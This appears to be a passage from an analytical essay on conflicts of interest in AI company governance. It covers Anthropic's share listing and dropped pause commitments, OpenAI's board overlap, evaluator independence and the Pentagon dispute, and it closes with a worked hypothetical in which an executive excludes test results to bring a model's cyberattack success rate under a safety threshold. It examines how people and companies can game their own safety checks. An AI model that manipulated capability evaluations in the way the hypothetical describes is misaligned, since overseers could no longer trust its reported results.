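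There is a serious argument for this change. If a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But the same argument would appeal to a company that simply wanted to keep going. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic has $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases. A company with commitments that large has a strong reason to find the argument convincing, whether or not it is correct.

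When the shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe and under human control. He added that it would "not bend to either business nor political pressure".

Amodei may be sincere, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if the company broke this pledge, because it depends on confidence. A person with a stake may become confident too early without noticing, so the company could keep the pledge as he understands it and still release a model that he would have held back if he had owned no shares. Outsiders could check a commitment to stop when a model has a certain ability and certain safeguards are missing.

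Amodei's account of past conduct is better evidence. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he defended Anthropic in October by saying that it had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety and had turned away firms under Chinese state control. Both decisions probably cost it revenue. An outsider judging this evidence would want to know whether something else, such as a shortage of computing power, could explain the delay, and whether anyone wrote down the reasons at the time. Amodei also chose the examples. A list of every release in the same period, including any that went ahead after someone at the company had asked for a delay, would be more informative.

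### The statement against Anthropic

The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it has weakened its safety pledges while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and is trying to amass power in the name of the greater good.

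*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's main charges against Anthropic: it presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, it dropped the commitments to pause, and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Readers can check most of this without knowing anyone's motives. Mowshowitz, for example, found that the filing makes self-improvement the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

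Mowshowitz (2026) also gives a less one-sided account of the lobbying in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He calls Anthropic's draft AI bill, which leaked in October, stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the main bill it was based on. But he doubts that it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

The claim that Anthropic wants to amass power is different because it is about motive. Someone could drop a promise to pause because they were ambitious or because they sincerely thought the promise had become useless. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, allows for sincerity when he warns of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This is a charge of self-deception, so an honest denial from Amodei would do little to answer it.

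The critics have stakes too. Some signatories run other AI companies, and the Center campaigns on the dangers of AI. Those stakes are a reason to check whether the critics left anything out, but they don't make the dropped commitments any less real. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, count more than 1,000 signatures. Since the signatories include both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, they probably share fewer errors than colleagues at one company would. But most of them have never seen Anthropic make a decision, and they all endorsed the same text, so the number of signatures adds little evidence beyond the charges themselves.

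Amodei's remarks at the listing were about commercial pressure in general and were not a direct reply. Dave Karpf had already made a criticism that no reply about motives could answer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objects to an industry that polices itself while its leading company prepares to sell shares.

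### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's formal safeguards look stronger. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety. But Gioino reports that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board. Gioino also reports Fried's view that the chief executive, Sam Altman, selected the current board himself.

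Having the same people on both boards matters even if all of them are honest. A director may spend the morning planning a launch as a member of the company's board and then be asked to judge its safety in the afternoon. The buyers' and sellers' agents in the valuation experiments couldn't put their role aside even after one short session. The person under review also shouldn't choose the reviewers.

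Employees can also limit a board's power. OpenAI's previous board used its legal power to fire Altman in November 2023, but nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. Most of the staff at any successful AI company now have a large financial stake in it, so Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat, whatever their legal powers.

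At the trial over Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Sam Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) also reports testimony against him. Helen Toner, a former director, described a pattern of behaviour related to his candour and resistance to oversight. His co-founder Ilya Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

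Altman's statement is very weak evidence, because a dishonest person would also have made it. The memo is stronger evidence, since Sutskever knew Altman well and wrote it for the board before the dispute became public. He later supported Altman's return, but he said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed, so his support didn't retract the accusation. Neither he nor Toner is neutral, however, because the board lost its fight with Altman and Sutskever has since founded a rival company.

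In the same testimony, Altman said OpenAI's founders didn't think one person should control human-level AI, "no matter how good their intents are". By that reasoning, his own honesty can't settle how much power he should have.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a listed company, and has no trust or foundation of its own that elects directors. Its researchers may care as much about safety as anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI, but if they disagree with their managers about a release, people responsible for Alphabet's profits make the final decision.

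| | Who can stop a release | Who could get round them | What outsiders must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A board on which the trust elects the majority | All seven founders, with a majority of voting shareholders | The founders would accept a costly delay |
| OpenAI | The Foundation's safety committee | Foundation directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the company's board | Directors judge safety apart from the company's interests |
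| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's managers and directors | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom its founders have long held most of the votes | Managers would put safety ahead of profit |

### Who chooses a model's values

Developers also decide how their models should behave when people disagree about right and wrong. Anthropic writes these decisions into a document called a constitution, and OpenAI writes them into a Model Spec. Employees draft the text, and the company decides whose advice to take.

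The people in charge rarely claim to be especially fit for this. Olah said at the Vatican that it wasn't mainly a question for computer science. Amodei has said that AI must answer to democracy and must not take away people's free will (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Such modesty is more believable than a claim to special wisdom. But it doesn't give anyone else a say, and it may make listeners more willing to trust the speaker with a power he has just said he shouldn't hold alone.

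Outsiders can check some of these choices for bias without asking about motives. Suppose a developer writes a rule on how its model should discuss AI companies' safety records. It could draft 50 answers about itself, copy them with a rival's name in place of its own, and have a separate group of reviewers judge which answers in each set are fair. If reviewers accept a gentle answer about the developer but call the same answer about the rival too soft, the rule needs revising. A company could also publish the advice it rejected. Readers learn more from the suggestions it turned down than from knowing that it consulted, say, 30 religious leaders.

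Swapping names wouldn't resolve deeper disagreements, such as how far a model should defer to a user's religion, because there may be no neutral answer to find. In these cases the developer has to say that it made a choice, and outsiders have to decide whether they accept its right to make it.

### Evaluators and safety staff

An outside evaluator can depend on a developer for money and for access to its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has said that it doesn't take money from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free computing credits from them. Not taking payment removes the simplest reason to please a developer. But METR can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides access, so it still has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer.

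A central fund like the one in Gujarat would pay evaluators but wouldn't give them access. A regulator could require developers to give access to whichever evaluator it assigned, so that an evaluator wouldn't lose its next job for writing a harsh report. Without such a rule, evaluators' past behavior is useful evidence. Mowshowitz recounts that METR has publicly questioned the methodology of a risk report, and criticism from an evaluator that needs access is more informative than praise.

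Anthropic plans to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company and get a much better view of how it makes decisions. They might learn, for example, that staff repeated only the failed tests, which no final report would mention. The evidence on brief contact with a client is inconclusive, but months of daily contact with the people they are judging could easily make evaluators loyal to them. Short postings, an outside employer and a manager who never visits the company would reduce that risk.

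The right to publish matters as much as money. If a developer can keep an unfavourable report private, the public may see only praise even if every evaluator is honest. The developer could avoid this by announcing each evaluation before it begins, so that people would notice if a report never appeared.

Employees need similar protection. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares for this reason, and it dropped the terms. But while such agreements were in force, nobody could treat former employees' silence as a sign that they had no complaints.

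Current safety staff often own part of their company. NPR puts the combined stake of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average if that figure excludes the founders. It reports that employees other than founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. Suppose a safety researcher has $5 million in shares and thinks delaying a model would lower the share price by 4 percent. She would expect a delay to cost her $200,000. She may recommend it anyway, but a company that wants people to believe her when she says a model is ready could pay her entirely in cash.

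Rules for AI evaluators are much less developed than those for financial auditors. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions. A California law from the same year requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. Readers of these disclosures would still need to know who chose the evaluator, who paid and whether the developer could suppress the result. An evaluator could publish all of this on one page, along with any shares its staff own and any jobs they have discussed with developers.

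### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments could take over some of these checks, but officials have their own interests too. They may want a later job in the industry, a victory over a political opponent or more control over a useful technology. US law makes it a crime for most officials in the executive branch to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, but it exempts the president and vice-president and doesn't cover motives such as ambition or loyalty.

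The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it can be to separate an official reason from a motive. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security.

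Each side gave a reason that an impartial person could hold. A military might reasonably refuse to let a supplier decide which missions its software can support, and a developer might just as reasonably refuse to sell a system for purposes it considers dangerous or wrong. Each side also had something else to gain. Officials could show other suppliers what happens to a company that refuses, while Anthropic could strengthen its reputation with staff and customers who care about its principles.

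*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes how two federal courts reached different results on designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

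Both findings can be true, because retaliation concerns why officials acted, and a security risk is a reason to act whatever their motive. Officials could have had a real risk on record for months and acted on it only after becoming angry at the company.

An outsider could learn something about the officials' motive by comparing how they treated different suppliers. Every AI developer can influence its own models, so officials who worried only about that ability should worry about other developers too. If they labelled only the one that had argued with them, that would count against their stated reason, though not conclusively, because a supplier that has already objected to some missions may be more likely to interfere with them. Emails from before the argument would be better evidence, especially if anyone had raised the security risk while relations were still good.

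The dispute also affects how to read what Anthropic tells investors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company warned its position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". This warning is weak evidence that Anthropic was willing to accept losses for its principles, because companies list almost every imaginable danger in such filings, partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding one. The lost government business is much better evidence.

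### Does a mission constrain a company?

Some critics think that an AI company's account of its values changes to suit whatever the company does. In their view, most of the staff mean well and many safety projects are genuine, but the projects survive only while they require little sacrifice. When putting safety first would make the company lose its lead, it finds a reason why continuing is the responsible choice. Employees who can't accept the reason leave, and those who remain can sincerely say that everyone around them cares about safety.

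This view fits much of the evidence on motivated reasoning, as well as some events. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very capable AI, then dissolved the team less than a year later. Anthropic kept its commitments to pause only until it came close to needing them. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), who signed the statement against Anthropic, argues that people who choose to build a dangerous technology have an even greater duty to change the circumstances they say force them to build it. He also argues that the company's leaders don't act as their stated beliefs would require.

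Others think mission and reputation do hold companies back. Anthropic hired many people by promising to be careful, and it would struggle to replace them if they left together. Mowshowitz, who is often critical, says it has sometimes done things he greatly appreciates "at substantial cost". In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a mainly critical essay, CA23 (2026) accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success gives it influence over policy. A company could also change its tactics while keeping its values. If it learned that its promise to pause would not slow anyone else, dropping the promise might be an honest response.

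The two views differ most over acts that hurt the business, such as the refusal to give the Pentagon what it wanted. Suppose a reader starts with even odds between "the company always sets its mission aside when following it would hurt the business" and "the company sometimes puts its mission first". She thinks a company of the first kind had an 80 percent chance of dropping its commitments to pause, and a company of the second kind 40 percent, so the dropped commitments double the odds on the first view. She thinks the first kind had only a 10 percent chance of refusing the Pentagon, compared with 40 percent for the second, so the refusal divides the odds by four. She ends with a 33 percent chance that the first view is right.

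A more suspicious reader might agree about everything except the refusal. He thinks a company interested only in power would have been just as likely to refuse, at 40 percent, because giving in would have let officials dictate terms for years. The refusal therefore doesn't change his estimate, and he ends at 67 percent. These figures are invented, but much of the real disagreement has this form. The two readers can't settle theirs by learning more about how sincere Amodei is.

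If a suspicious reader treats every broken promise as proof of his suspicions, and every promise the company keeps against its own interest as a bid for power, no conduct could change his mind. Smith and Miller similarly objected that no evidence could count against Nisbett and Wilson's theory of introspection. The reader could avoid this problem by writing down now which future act would surprise him. A defender of the company should likewise write down which broken promise would change his mind.

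### One release decision, from claim to outcome

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model will help with serious cyberattacks. The developer has promised to delay the release if the model succeeds in more than 2 percent of valid tests. The model succeeds in nine of 200, or 4.5 percent. A rival launched a similar model four days earlier. The executive in charge asks her team to look for faulty tests, and they exclude six of the nine successes. That leaves three successes in 194 tests, or 1.5 percent, and she approves the release.

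She tells the board, "The tests convinced me. My shares made no difference, and I would have waited if the model were dangerous." The directors can accept that she now thinks the model is safe, but introspection can hardly support her claims about her shares' influence and what she would have done.

She explains the six exclusions clearly and in detail, but she has the test report open in front of her. The directors should pay more attention to which of her decisions her stake could have influenced. It is usually obvious whether the model succeeded, but deciding whether a test was faulty takes judgement.

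So the directors look at the record. Emails show that she asked for the search only after seeing the total, and that nobody examined the 191 failures. In earlier releases, the team made eight corrections to test results, and all eight helped the company. If corrections were equally likely to help or hurt, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. But faulty tests may produce more false successes than false failures, so the directors use a less extreme estimate. They think an unbiased executive would have a 5 percent chance of such a record and a biased one 40 percent.

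The board first put the chance that her stake was affecting her decisions at 30 percent. Her statement, again with a likelihood ratio of 0.89, lowers that to 28 percent, and the record then raises it to 75 percent. That is a strong reason to check her decision, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because she could be biased and still be right about the six tests.

Several safeguards might have been in place:

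| Safeguard | What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| She discloses her shares | The directors are warned, but see only three successes in 194 tests | Release |
| Ten colleagues vouch for her | All of them have read the same report | Release |
| A deputy without shares decides | The deputy uses the same corrected figures | Release |
| The company sets its limit in advance | Three successes are within the limit | Release |
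| Outsiders repeat 40 tests chosen at random | They may or may not see a success | Unclear |
| Someone who can't see the outcomes decides which tests were faulty | Two successes and 18 failures drop out, leaving seven successes in 180 tests | Delay |

The first four checks don't change the outcome because the bias had already affected the figures. Even recusal fails, since the executive chose what to exclude before she recused herself. Repeated tests are less useful here than they were for the factories because successes are rare. If the true rate is 3.9 percent, as the blind review suggests, outsiders have about an 80 percent chance of seeing at least one success in 40 tests, but they would have a 46 percent chance even if her figure of 1.5 percent were correct.

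The blind review would change the decision if the company had to follow it. Otherwise she could argue that a less careful rival already has the customers, and the company would release the model anyway. An outside committee with a veto could hold the release until the developer improved the model's safeguards and tested it again. But a committee that saw only the figure of three in 194 would have approved the release. A board like Anthropic's or a committee like OpenAI's would not have helped much unless someone with no stake in the outcome had also checked how the company counted its results.

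If the reviewer had instead excluded seven of the successes and 13 of the failures, the model would have succeeded in two of 180 valid tests, well within the limit. The company could then have released the model that week, and the directors wouldn't have needed to decide whether to believe what she said about her shares.
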